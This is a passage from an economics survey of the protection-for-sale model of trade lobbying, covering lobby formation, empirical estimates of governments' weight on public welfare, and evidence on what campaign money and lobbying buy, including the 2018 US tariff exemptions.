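A single lobby has to compensate the government only for the harm to the public. Suppose the steel mills are the only lobby, and their owners are a negligible share of the population. The mills always make 80 tonnes, the world price is $100 a tonne, and the country imports 36 tonnes under free trade and 0.8 tonnes less for each $1 of tariff. If a = 5, the formula gives a tariff of $20 a tonne, and imports fall to 20 tonnes. The mills gain $1,600. Buyers lose $2,160, of which $400 comes back to citizens as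 tariff revenue. The deadweight loss is $160, so the mills have to pay the government five times that, or $800, and they keep the other $800 of their gain.

The government ends up exactly as well off as under free trade, so the lobby keeps all the surplus from their deal. The same can happen with several lobbies. Bombardini (2008) points out in *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation* that if the owners in every industry are a negligible share of the population, the lobbies have no reason to oppose each other's tariffs. Each then pays only for the deadweight loss it causes.

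In this example the mills pay half of what they gain, but a payment can be much smaller than the gain. If a trade agreement capped the tariff at $5, the mills would gain $400, the deadweight loss would be only $10, and the payment would be $50, an eighth of the gain. The share is smaller because the deadweight loss rises with the square of the tariff, while the mills' gain rises only in proportion to it. A payment may also be small because the government cares little about the harm. If a were 1, the mills would pay $10 for the $5 tariff.

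A small contribution therefore doesn't imply that the contributor has little influence. Imai and colleagues describe a numerical example in which organised industries that face heavy import competition contribute very little, so low contributions alone can't identify the unorganised industries. Goldberg and Maggi go further and conclude that the model makes no simple prediction about contributions, because contributions are sensitive to how decisions are made.

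Lobbies may also have to pay when they get no protection. If two industries each have a lobby that represents half the population, the result is free trade. But if the first lobby offered nothing, the government would listen only to the second. With a at 5 and z/e at 2 for both goods, the second industry would get a tariff of about 22 percent, and imports that compete with the first would get a subsidy of about 15 percent. To prevent this, the first lobby has to compensate the government and the second lobby for what they would have gained. The second lobby is in the same position, so both pay for free trade, which they could have had for nothing if neither had lobbied.

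Grossman and Helpman found a similar pattern of payments in their model of an election. In the model, interest groups rarely give more than they need to influence a party's position. They typically give to both parties, as groups in the United States and Israel do. A group that wanted its favourite party to win would have no reason to fund the other.

### Who gets organised

So far, the model has taken as given which industries are organised. In the classic explanation, published in 1965, Mancur Olson argued that a group's members may fail to act together even when they would all benefit, because each can enjoy the result without paying for it. A steel tariff raises the price for every steelmaker, including those that gave nothing to the campaign. Olson expected groups with a few large members to do better than groups with many small ones, because a large member may gain enough to act on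 its own. Households that buy goods made of steel and users of an AI assistant are both numerous, and each has too little at stake to pay for a campaign.

*Endogenous Lobby Formation and Endogenous Protection* (Mitra, 1999) extends Grossman and Helpman's model to include the decision to form a lobby. An industry organises if its members' total gain from lobbying exceeds the cost of setting up a lobby. Industries that organise have more capital and fewer owners, face less elastic demand, and are less geographically dispersed than the rest. Greater inequality of wealth leads to more lobbies and, in most cases, to more protection for each of them.

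Mitra also found that, under certain conditions, free trade can result when the government cares very little about welfare, as well as when it cares a great deal. A possible explanation from the formula is that if a government wants contributions so much that nearly every industry finds it worthwhile to organise, and nearly everyone has a stake in some industry, then α_L approaches 1 and the lobbies neutralise each other. Under those conditions, a government that cared somewhat more about welfare could end up with higher tariffs.

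In Mitra's model, an industry is either organised or not. Bombardini found this too crude, and in her model each firm decides whether to contribute. To do so, it must first spend a fixed amount on things like hiring a lobbyist and finding out which politicians sit on which committees. The share of the industry's output produced by contributing firms then replaces I in the formula. In the example with a 44 percent tariff, if contributing firms produced only half the output and α_L stayed at 0.2, the tariff would be about 13 percent.

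Because this game can have several equilibria, Bombardini chooses one by assuming that a firm joins the lobby only if this raises the combined profit of the firm and the existing members, after contributions and the fixed cost. In the version she solves in full, with fixed output and straight-line demand, a firm of size K joins if K²/(2ab) is at least the fixed cost, regardless of the other firms' sizes. Here b is the number of tonnes by which demand falls when the price rises by $1.

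The steel example with a $20 tariff fits this version, with a = 5 and b = 0.8. If the fixed cost is $100, a firm has to make at least 28.3 tonnes to join. The table shows three ways to divide the same 80 tonnes among firms.

| Tonnes made by each firm | Firms that lobby | Tariff per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | Both | $20 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10 | The largest | $12.50 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | None | $0 |

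With one large firm and three small ones, the large firm gains $212.50 after paying its contribution and the fixed cost. The small firms together gain $375 and pay nothing.

Four equal firms would be $400 better off in total if they all lobbied than if none did. But if three of them were already lobbying, the fourth would add only $50 to the four firms' combined profit, before subtracting its fixed cost of $100, so they would do better to leave it out and let it enjoy the tariff for free. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining three firms, and so on until no lobby is left.

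Bombardini tested these ideas on 226 American manufacturing industries. She took the spread of firm sizes from the 1987 census of manufactures and matched records of campaign contributions to company accounts. She measured protection as the share of an industry's products that non-tariff barriers covered in 1983. Industries with a wider spread of firm sizes had more protection, even after she controlled for average size and the variables in the original formula. With the two measures of firm size added, the regression explained about a third more variation in protection. In all but one industry, the smallest contributing firm was larger than the average firm.

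Protection could affect firm size, which would make the result hard to interpret. Bombardini dealt with this by predicting the sizes of American firms from those of European firms in the same industries, which American trade barriers are unlikely to affect much. This makes the finding more convincing, though her data on contributing firms come mostly from listed companies and are less informative about smaller private ones.

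Gawande and Magee, in *Free Riding and Protection for Sale*, also allowed industries to be partly organised. They concluded that free riding among American manufacturers helps explain why earlier tests had found surprisingly high values of a. If an industry's lobby is weak because most of its firms don't contribute, its low tariff is not good evidence that the government resisted lobbying.

Olson's argument seems to imply that competitive industries with many firms should be the worst at lobbying together. Bombardini and Trebbi (2009), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found nearly the opposite. They used the reports that American lobbyists have had to file since the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which list the client, the fee and the issue. Campaign contributions come with no such statement of purpose and are much smaller: congressional candidates received $345 million over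 the 2005–2006 cycle, compared with lobbying expenditure of $2.59 billion in 2006 alone.

Bombardini and Trebbi matched 3,448 clients to industries and calculated how each industry's spending on trade lobbying in 1999–2001 was split between individual firms and trade associations. Firms tended to lobby through an association in industries with many similar firms and easily substitutable products, and alone in concentrated industries with more distinctive products.

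Their explanation is that a firm can often ask for a tariff on its own product instead of one for the whole industry. This is worth doing if its customers have no close substitute. If they can easily switch to another domestic firm's product, a higher price will only drive them away, and the firm would rather see the price of every product go up. An association can lobby for that. Free riding still occurs in their model and works in the other direction, so the effect of concentration could in principle go either way, but greater substitutability can only favour lobbying through an association.

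Industries that lobbied mainly through associations also had more protection. This is only a correlation, and industries with a good chance of winning a general tariff may be the ones that maintain an association. Over 84 percent of industries lobbied on trade at some point between 1998 and 2008, which is more awkward for the original formula. If nearly every industry is organised, a variable that is either 0 or 1 can't explain much of the difference between industries.

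### Customers and exporters on the other side

An industry's lobbying success also depends on whether anyone with money opposes it. In Grossman and Helpman's model, only members of other lobbies oppose a steel tariff, and they do so as consumers. Carmakers have much more at stake because they buy steel as an input. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, note that General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler joined their rivals Toyota, Honda and Nissan to fight American duties on steel. In the paper's data, about half of manufacturing output goes to other producers rather than final consumers, so such opposition could be common.

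They assume that every industry has a lobby and that the lobbies' members are a small share of the population. The formula then becomes

t/(1 + t) = (1/a) × (domestic output − output that domestic producers use as an input)/(imports × e).

With a at 5 and z/e at 2, an industry that sold only to households would get a tariff of about 67 percent. If half its output went to other industries, the tariff would be 25 percent. An industry that sold everything to other producers would get no tariff, because its customers would lose as much from a higher price as it gained.

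Gawande and colleagues tested this with tariffs on 28 manufacturing industries in 42 countries between 1988 and 2000. They adjusted each tariff for output, imports and the import elasticity, then compared it with the share of the industry's output that producers used as an input. In most countries, industries that sold more to other producers had significantly lower adjusted tariffs. The relationship had the same direction in eleven other countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sweden, but the statistical evidence there was weaker.

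The estimated effects of suppliers and customers on the tariff were generally close in size, as they should be if governments value their contributions equally, but formal tests rejected exact equality in a sizeable minority of countries. Including customers also lowers the estimate of *a* everywhere, though Gawande and colleagues acknowledge that this is a consequence of how they set up the equation, not a finding. The comparison across industries is better evidence that customers' lobbying matters, but it is still indirect, because few countries outside the United States require firms to report contributions.

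Events abroad can also create opposition to protection. Krishna and Mitra (2003) combined the menu auction with lobby formation to study what happens when a trading partner unilaterally lowers its tariffs. Exporters then have more to gain from trade, which may lead them to form a lobby and campaign against protection at home. One country's tariff cut can therefore lead to a cut by the other without any agreement between the two governments.

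Sometimes, however, the people who lose from a policy have no lobby to oppose it. Grossman and Helpman give the example of a free trade agreement that leads a country to buy from its new partner goods that it could have bought more cheaply elsewhere. The partner's exporters gain and will pay to get the agreement. Domestic producers have little reason to resist, because the new imports replace other imports rather than their own sales. An agreement that created new trade would be better for the public, but it would hurt domestic producers, who would pay to stop it. Grossman and Helpman conclude that free trade agreements are most likely to be politically viable when they may harm the public.

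## The weight on public welfare: tests on tariff data

Public statistics cover output, imports and trade barriers, but not the weight a government puts on public welfare (a) or the share of the population represented by a lobby (α_L). Economists testing the protection-for-sale formula therefore infer both from how protection differs between industries.

### From the formula to a regression

According to the formula, t/(1 + t) is proportional to z/e, which is output divided by imports and then by the import-demand elasticity. The factor of proportionality is (1 − α_L)/(a + α_L) for an organised industry and −α_L/(a + α_L) for an unorganised one. Researchers can estimate both factors with one regression across industries:

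t/(1 + t) = γ(z/e) + δI(z/e) + ε.

As before, I is 1 for an organised industry and 0 for any other. The error term ε covers measurement errors and everything the model leaves out. The slope is γ for unorganised industries and γ + δ for organised ones.

The model predicts that γ is negative, δ is positive, and their sum is positive, so protection should fall with import competition in organised industries and rise with it in the others.

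Matching the regression to the formula gives α_L = −γ/δ and a = (1 + γ)/δ. In the steel example, with a at 5 and α_L at 0.2, γ would be about −0.04 and δ about 0.19. A small δ implies a large a, because a government must care little about lobbies' money if they make little difference to protection. An α_L close to 1 means that γ and δ nearly cancel, so protection in organised industries hardly varies with z/e.

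### American trade barriers in 1983

Goldberg and Maggi applied this method to 107 American manufacturing industries. They measured non-tariff barriers rather than tariffs because the United States negotiates its tariffs with other countries, while the government in the model acts alone. They used the coverage ratio, the share of an industry's imports that consists of products with at least one such barrier. This ratio averaged 13 percent in 1983, and 39 percent of the industries had no barriers.

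The coverage ratio records whether a barrier exists, but not how much it keeps out. For cars it was only 7 percent, although Goldberg had earlier estimated that Japan's limits on its car exports had the effect of a tariff of about 60 percent. Goldberg and Maggi therefore repeated the analysis with the ratios doubled and tripled, and the results changed little. Even when scaled up, a coverage ratio is never negative, so it can't reveal the import subsidies that the model predicts for unorganised industries.

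Goldberg and Maggi used campaign contributions from the 1981–1982 congressional elections to decide which industries were organised. Taken literally, the model treats any industry that contributes as organised. But every industry had given something, often for reasons unrelated to trade, so they set a threshold at a natural gap in the data. They classed 44 industries as unorganised, including toys, footwear, newspapers and, perhaps surprisingly, iron and steel foundries. Machinery, chemicals and transport equipment were well above the threshold.

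They estimated γ at −0.0093 and δ at 0.0106. Both have the predicted sign and are statistically significant. Their sum, 0.0013, is positive as predicted but too small to distinguish from zero. So the two groups seem to differ, and unorganised industries behave as the model predicts, but the evidence on organised industries is weak.

Goldberg and Maggi wrote the government's objective as βW + (1 − β)C, where W is welfare and C is contributions, so *a* equals β/(1 − β). They put β at around 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for contributions and makes *a* equal to 49. This ratio is very sensitive to rounding. Their main specification has a β of 0.986, which makes *a* about 70, but applying the paper's formula to its printed coefficients gives about 93. The 95 percent confidence interval for β, from 0.97 to 0.99, gives values of *a* from 32 to 99. Their 1997 working paper reported a range of 50 to 88.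 They found the size of the weight surprising, but they could still reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

Goldberg and Maggi also added variables that should not matter if the model is right, such as union membership and market concentration. None improved the fit significantly, though unemployment and the number of jobs in an industry came close. The model's own variables did not do much better. Adding them to an equation with only a constant raises the log-likelihood from −134.9 to −132.04. They call this improvement significant, but it narrowly misses the 5 percent level in the usual likelihood-ratio test.

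Even a perfect fit would not have been evidence for a menu auction in particular, because Goldberg and Maggi model lobbying as a Nash bargain, which leads to the same tariffs as the auction, and their test uses payments only to sort industries into two groups.

### Estimates from other data

Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also used American non-tariff barriers and tested the model's predictions about lobbying expenditure as well as protection. They concluded that the model deserved serious consideration. Mitra, Thomakos and Ulubasoglu (2002) estimated the model for Turkey, and McCalman (2004) did so for Australia. Imai and colleagues report in their survey that all these studies found the predicted signs, and the survey lists the values of a and α_L.

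Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, compared 54 countries using tariffs from 1988 to 2000. They again assumed that every industry has a lobby and that lobby members are a negligible share of the population. The formula then simplifies to t/(1 + t) = (1/a)(z/e), so dividing t/(1 + t) by z/e gives an estimate of 1/a for each industry and year. They averaged these estimates for each country.

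| Study | Country | a | α_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Maggi | United States | 70 | 0.88 |
| Gawande and Bandyopadhyay | United States | 3,175 | 0.98 |
| Mitra and colleagues | Turkey | 85 | 0.68 |
| McCalman | Australia | 41 | 0.88 |
| Gawande and colleagues | Singapore | 404 | Assumed negligible |
| Gawande and colleagues | Japan | 37.8 | Assumed negligible |
| Gawande and colleagues | India | 2.72 | Assumed negligible |
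| Gawande and colleagues | Nepal | 0.06 | Assumed negligible |

The cross-country estimates look more believable. The estimated a is generally higher in rich countries than in poor ones, and the ranking is fairly similar to Transparency International's ranking of perceived corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Some estimates are odd, such as a low value for Mexico and values of only 3 to 5 for Norway, Ireland and the Netherlands.

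Part of the difference from the earlier studies may come from how a is calculated. Suppose two organised industries both have a t/(1 + t) of 0.1 and an elasticity of 1, but z is 1 in the first and 100 in the second. The method of Gawande and colleagues averages 0.1 and 0.001, which gives an a of about 20. A regression through the origin depends almost entirely on the second industry and gives an a of about 990. The two methods would agree if the formula held exactly, so a large gap between them is a sign that the formula doesn't hold exactly.

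Gawande and colleagues then asked why a varies among 50 democracies. In Grossman and Helpman's model of elections, governments care more about welfare when more voters are well informed. Consistent with this, a was about 28 percent lower where illiteracy was 10 percentage points higher, and about 38 percent higher where the urban share of the population was 10 points higher. But literacy and urbanisation also tend to rise with national income, so information may not be the cause. Electing the legislature by proportional representation made no clear difference to a.

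### A puzzling combination

The early estimates of a and α_L are hard to believe together. With an a of 70, the American government would refuse $69 in contributions for a policy that cost the public $1. With an α_L of 0.88, almost nine in ten Americans would belong to a lobby that bids on trade policy, even though over 40 percent of the industries in the data counted as unorganised. The estimate of α_L is also imprecise. In one version its confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.26, which is impossible at the upper end because a share of the population cannot exceed 1.

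If z/e is 2, as in the steel example, Goldberg and Maggi's estimates imply a tariff of about 0.3 percent for an industry with a lobby and an import subsidy of about 2.4 percent for an industry without one. Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's estimates imply a tariff of about 0.001 percent for the organised industry. With either set of estimates, the formula predicts noticeable protection only for industries with very few imports, so most of the actual protection in industries with substantial imports ends up in the error term.

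Goldberg and Maggi attribute the high a to the openness of the American economy, but Imai and colleagues think it is at odds with how small actual contributions are. In the model, a lobby has to pay at least a times the harm its tariff does to the public, so a government with an a of 70 would be very expensive to influence. None of the estimates of a in the table uses data on how much lobbies paid, and Imai and colleagues knew of only one study that did. Kee, Olarreaga and Silva (2005) looked at foreign exporters who lobbied for duty-free access to the American market. They compared the tariff revenue the United States loses by granting this access with the exporters' contributions, and found that the government seemed to value contributions five times as much as welfare. That makes a about 0.2, while the highest estimate for the United States is 3,175.

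### Proposed repairs

One possible explanation is that protection costs a country more than the original formula assumes. When a quota raises the price of imports, the government collects no tariff on them, and foreign exporters may keep some of the extra money. Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann (2006) added this loss to the model through a parameter for the share of the extra money that stays in the country.

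Suppose a country makes 80 tonnes of steel, imports 20, and has no trade barriers. A quota that raises the price by $1 causes almost no deadweight loss at first. But if foreigners keep a quarter of the extra dollar on each imported tonne, the country loses $5. With α_L at 0.2, lobby members gain $64 from everyone else, so a government whose a is above about 12.6 would refuse the quota. In the original formula, an organised industry always gets some protection, however high a is. When foreigners keep part of the gain, low protection is no longer a sign of an enormous a.

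Matschke (2005) added the cost of raising public revenue to the model. If other taxes discourage work, a dollar of tariff revenue is worth more than a dollar because the government can use it to cut those taxes. The government might then put a tariff on an industry's product even if the industry has no lobby, and it would have less reason to subsidise imports. This would remove one of the model's oddest predictions, that governments subsidise imports that compete with industries without lobbies.

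In Ederington and Minier's (2005) model, industries lobby over domestic policy as well as trade. An industry may then give money to get a tax break or a looser regulation without being organised on trade, which would explain why every industry in the American data contributes. Imai and colleagues note that estimating these broader models requires additional assumptions.

In a later paper, Mitra and colleagues (2006) assumed that all industries are organised and chose plausible values for α_L, which gave lower estimates of a. However, the regression then has only one slope, (1 − α_L)/(a + α_L), so the estimate of a depends on the value chosen for α_L. A slope of 0.01 implies an a of about 90 if α_L is 0.1, but only about 9 if α_L is 0.9.

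### Which industries are organised?

Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2013), in *A Quantile-based Test of Protection for Sale Model*, argue that the American studies put industries in the wrong groups, and that this could have produced the predicted signs even if the model were false.

In Imai and colleagues' numerical example, organised industries contribute between 0 and 40, and those facing the most import competition contribute the least. Any threshold within that range, like the one Goldberg and Maggi used, would therefore misclassify those industries as unorganised.

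Gawande and Bandyopadhyay used a different rule. Roughly, they classified an industry as organised if its contributions rose with imports from at least one of five trading partners. Imai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model instead predicts higher contributions where imports are lower, among otherwise similar organised industries. If the rule misclassified every industry, correcting the labels would reverse the findings. Protection would then rise with z/e among unorganised industries and fall among organised ones, which contradicts the model.

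Researchers often deal with a badly measured variable by using an instrument, another variable that is related to it but not to the error. Goldberg and Maggi did this, as did Gawande and Bandyopadhyay. According to Imai and colleagues, no instrument can work here because the misclassification depends on z/e itself, so anything that predicts z/e will also be related to the error.

They also built an artificial dataset in which the model is false. Organised industries have more protection than unorganised ones, but protection falls with z/e in both groups. Each organised industry's contribution equals its protection, and classifying industries by a contribution threshold misclassifies about half of the organised ones. The standard regression nevertheless gives a negative γ and a larger, positive δ, both highly significant. This happens because industries with a high z/e typically have low protection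 in these data, so the only ones that pass the threshold and count as organised are those with unusually high protection. Real contributions follow protection much less closely, so we can't infer from this example how large the bias was in the 1983 data.

Some studies avoid this problem by not using contributions to classify industries. McCalman counted an Australian industry as organised if it had filed an inquiry with the country's Tariff Board. Belloc (2007) used attendance at European Commission meetings on tariff policy. Both found support for the model. The European result is suspect, though, because contributions to the officials who set tariffs are illegal there. Imai and colleagues suggest that either the contributions are hidden or the support for the model is spurious.

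The elasticities are another weakness. American studies commonly took them from a 1986 paper by Shiells, Stern and Deardorff. Imai and colleagues point out that half of that paper's estimates have the wrong sign or are statistically insignificant. Goldberg and Maggi knew that these data were poor. The signs of their coefficients stayed the same when they left out the 11 industries whose elasticities had the wrong sign, and also when they omitted elasticities altogether.

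### Import surges and a test without labels

Goldberg and Maggi acknowledged that they were not strictly testing the model, because they had no well-specified alternative to compare it with. Imai and colleagues later supplied one. In their "surge protection" model, nobody bids, and an industry can get a quota when imports exceed a certain level, but only organised industries manage to apply. This resembles real procedures such as anti-dumping duties, which are meant to counter unfairly low prices from foreign firms, and safeguards, which give an industry temporary relief from imports.

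Imai and colleagues simulated this model with parameters chosen to match American data on, for example, how often industries are organised and the average coverage ratio. When they ran the standard regression on the simulated data, the coefficients were close to those of Goldberg and Maggi and of Gawande and Bandyopadhyay. The predicted signs are therefore weak evidence for an auction, since a rule about import surges can produce them too.

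The quantile test is meant to work without labelling industries as organised or unorganised. In the model, organised industries have more protection than unorganised ones at any given z/e. The most protected industries at each level of z/e should therefore be mostly organised, and among them protection should rise with z/e. A quantile regression can check this by fitting a line to a high percentile of protection, such as the 90th, instead of the average.

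Imai and colleagues applied the test to 242 industries from Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's data. The slope at the 90th percentile was negative in every version, and they found no significant evidence of a positive slope at any high percentile. They got similar results from a reconstruction of Goldberg and Maggi's lost data, but gave them little weight because the data covered only 104 industries. The surge protection model also produces negative slopes at high percentiles.

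This result fails to support the model but does not refute it. In the simplest version, the slope at the 90th percentile is −0.5 with a standard error of about 2. Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's estimates imply a slope for organised industries of about 0.06 on the same scale, which a test this imprecise could hardly have detected. Imai and colleagues mention the small sample as a possible explanation. They also note that unorganised industries could dominate the top percentiles if protection were much more erratic in those industries, though they think this unlikely.

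The conclusion that organised industries have a different pattern of protection holds up despite these problems, and Imai and colleagues suggest that it may be the main lesson of the data. The estimates of a are unreliable because they differ by a factor of more than 10,000 for the same country and depend on how researchers classify industries, arrange the equation and treat contributions. A high estimate of a is therefore poor evidence that a government is hard to buy.

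### Welfare weights without an auction

More recent work drops the menu auction and estimates only whom tariffs favour. In *Why is Trade Not Free?*, Adão, Costinot and colleagues (2023) use American tariffs in 2017 to infer how much weight policy implicitly gives to different groups of Americans. According to the paper's slides, the method relies only on constrained efficiency, meaning that the outcome is efficient given the policies available. Grossman and Helpman's model meets this condition, as do several other theories of trade politics.

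Suppose a slightly higher steel tariff would bring steelworkers $10 and cost everyone else $12. If the government is content with the tariff as it is, it must value a steelworker's dollar at about $1.20 of other people's money. Applying the same reasoning to many products at once gives a weight for each group.

In a later version of the paper, Adão, Becko and colleagues attribute about a third of the variation in American tariffs to redistribution between groups. The weights differ mainly by the sector people work in, and much less by where they live. According to BFI's *Why is Trade Not Free?* (2023), a research brief from the University of Chicago, a dollar of income in Idaho, the most favoured state, counts for only 8 percent more than one in West Virginia, the least favoured.

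One would expect this pattern if industries lobby for their own products, and it is harder to explain by politicians courting particular states. But the weights don't show what causes them. Steelworkers could have a high weight because their employers pay for it, because their union delivers votes, or because the public sympathises with them.

*A World Trading System For Whom?* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tariffs around the world. The small country in Grossman and Helpman's model cannot affect foreigners, so foreign welfare does not influence its decisions. Actual countries seem to consider foreign welfare, valuing a transfer to foreigners on average 25 percent less than one to their own residents. Countries that give more weight to foreigners also tend to receive more weight from other countries.

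## What political money buys: policy, access or information

The menu auction model assumes that lobbies pay for decisions. Data on whole industries can't confirm this, because an industry might give money and get protection without having bought it. Researchers can learn more when they can follow one firm's spending to a specific decision.

### Three readings of a contribution

Suppose an importer of pump parts gives $5,000 to a senator's campaign and later gets an exemption from a tariff. The donation may have been a *quid pro quo*, a payment in exchange for a particular decision, as in the menu auction. Or it may have bought *access*, if the senator's staff took a call they would otherwise have ignored and the importer's argument persuaded them.

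The money could also be a *signal*. Any importer can claim that a tariff will ruin it, so officials learn little from the claim. But a firm that would lose only $1,000 would not spend $5,000 to avoid the tariff, so spending $5,000 is evidence that the firm expects to lose at least that much. This works even if the official receives none of the money, so a lobbyist's fee can be as good a signal as a campaign contribution.

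All three readings predict that firms spending more will succeed more often, so a correlation between spending and success can't distinguish them. It helps to know who received the money, because an official who sells decisions should care about that, whereas a firm has the same amount at stake whichever party it gave to. It also helps to know whether officials respond to information that comes without money. Checking whether favours go to the firms that need them most is less useful, because those firms would also bid the most in an auction. Access is the hardest to identify, since a hearing is valuable mainly for what the firm can say in it.

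### Is there enough money to buy policy?

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given the value of the policies at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) took up his question with newer figures in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and other organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, in a year when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

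By one estimate, the House of Representatives would have voted 210 to 203 to end the sugar subsidy in 1985 if the sugar industry had made no contributions. The industry gave $192,000, and the subsidy survived. Government auditors later estimated that the subsidy transferred $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry, which over five years comes to more than $26,000 for every dollar contributed.

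Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that if returns like this were normal, other firms would rush to give. Yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500 companies had no political action committee, a fund through which a company's managers give to campaigns. Only 4 percent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit of $10,000, and the average was $1,700.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donors' position. They then analyzed House members' scores for how often they voted with the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate committees changed a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it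 by more than 30. When they compared each member's votes only with that member's own votes in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

Their explanation is that most donors aren't investing. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, with an average contribution of about $115, and Ansolabehere and colleagues compare these contributions to charitable giving. Candidates who need more money can raise it from these people, so interest groups have little leverage. One possible reason interest groups give at all is to gain access, since a contribution may help a lobbyist get an appointment. In 1997–1998 they spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times as much as on contributions.

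A lobby could still be buying policy with small payments. In the menu auction, a lobby without organised opponents has to pay only *a* times the deadweight loss, which can be far less than the policy is worth to it.

Even so, the sugar figures are hard to explain. If the deadweight loss was only 1 percent of a $5 billion transfer, it came to $50 million. A payment of $192,000 would compensate the government for that loss only if *a* were below 0.004, which means the government would let the public lose about $260 for each dollar of contributions. By contrast, some researchers have used American trade barriers to estimate *a* at 70 or more. Either the government cared almost nothing about the public, or the sugar industry had something else to offer, such as votes in farm districts.

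Ansolabehere and colleagues acknowledge models in which donors get large benefits for small contributions, but find them unrealistic because they assume that no new donors will enter. This objection would be stronger if every new donor made the subsidy more expensive. In the menu auction, a new donor raises the price only by bidding against the subsidy, and those who lose most from the subsidy are millions of households that find it hard to organise. It remains puzzling that so many large companies had no political action committee.

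In the menu auction, a new donor raises the price of a subsidy only by bidding against it, but the main losers from the subsidy are millions of households that find it hard to organise. It is still puzzling that so many large companies had no political action committee.

Votes in Congress are also an incomplete test of what political money buys. They are public and come at the end of the process, while a firm may care more about a clause added in committee or an agency ruling.

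### Exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on China

In July 2018, the United States began imposing tariffs that eventually covered most imports from China. Firms could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the president's trade agency, to exempt a product. The agency said it would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China.

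*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched 7,015 tariff exemption requests from publicly traded companies to records of the companies' political spending. The agency had granted 14.6 percent of these requests. The researchers used spending from the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so that it could not have been a response to the tariffs. They explain in ProMarket that this assumes both Trump's victory and the tariffs came as a surprise.

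They measured spending relative to each firm's assets and controlled for the agency's criteria, the type of product, and the firm's industry, size and profitability. The table gives the estimated effect of spending one standard deviation more.

| Type of spending | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Contributions to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| Contributions to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
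| Lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |

The contributions were small. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024), $35,000 to Republicans was enough to raise the chance of approval by 3.9 points, and as little as $4,000 to Democrats lowered it. Fotak and colleagues estimate from stock prices that an approval added about $51 million to the median firm's value. Because the average applicant filed about 19 requests, the researchers put the expected gain from the extra Republican contributions at $39 million, roughly a thousand times the cost.

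They read the results for contributions as evidence of a quid pro quo. Firms that gave to Democrats had no less information to offer about their products, so an agency that wanted only information would have had no reason to reject them more often. The pattern also held among products for which some applicants had succeeded and others had failed. The effect of lobbying could reflect either a quid pro quo or the information firms provided, and it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the state where a firm was based.

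The threat of punishment may also help explain Tullock's puzzle. A firm that backs the losing party could be worse off than one that gave nothing, so firms have a reason to give little or to give to both sides. Firms that gave to both parties filed about three quarters of the requests from donors.

Some of the evidence fits less well with the idea that firms bought exemptions. Firms that contributed to Trump's inauguration were no more likely to get them, although an administration selling favours would be expected to reward those donors. Anyone who imported an exempted product could benefit, including firms that had given to Democrats. The same pattern could also have arisen if the administration gave a hearing only to its political allies, so the results do not rule out access. Political spending was also far from decisive. The agency almost never exempted products that were strategically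 important to China, and Fotak and colleagues attribute a net 94 of the 1,022 approvals to political spending.

Fotak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14,671 requests for exemption from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs and found no relationship between political spending and approval. The Department of Commerce handled these requests, the public could comment on them, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues had expected this oversight to reduce the effect of political spending. That explanation is plausible, but the department also approved almost 89 percent of the requests, so most firms had little need for political influence.

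### When lobbying informs

Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, interprets the same China exemptions very differently from Fotak and colleagues, who stress that the trade agency worked without effective oversight. Yan emphasizes that the agency's small staff had to judge more than 50,000 requests and relied on what firms told it, which made credible information valuable.

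In Yan's model, the government first sets the tariff. Each firm then learns privately how much an exemption would matter and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to lobby. If a firm lobbies, the government receives a noisy signal of the exemption's true effect, updates its beliefs and decides whether to approve the request. The government has political aims and may, for example, favour domestic producers over firms that use Chinese parts. Lobbying does not change these aims, but it gives the government better information for pursuing them.

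Yan fitted the model to data on the requests and compared the result with a world without lobbying. Lobbying reduced the average tariff from 24.3 to 20.7 percent, because the government expected a higher tariff to lead more firms to spend money on lobbying and counted that spending as a cost. Lobbying also raised the approval rate from 4.8 to 7.9 percent and directed exemptions to the products for which the tariff did the most harm. Together, these effects reduced the welfare loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent.

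The model assumes that lobbying can only inform, so it cannot test whether lobbying informs officials or buys decisions. The 18 percent is an estimate of how much lobbying helped if that assumption is right. The raw data are compatible with this assumption. Firms that lobbied on the tariffs won 22 percent of their requests, compared with 13 percent for all firms, but many that lobbied won nothing and still had to pay their lobbyists. A bidder in a menu auction, by contrast, pays only what it promised for the decision the agent actually makes. In this respect, lobbying fees resemble a costly signal more than a bid.

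The best evidence that information matters on its own comes from an older programme for suspending tariffs on particular products. In *Protection for Free?*, Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied more than 1,400 suspension bills in Congress between 1999 and 2006. A single importing firm requested each bill. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, then asked domestic producers of similar goods whether they objected, and about one bill in six drew opposition.

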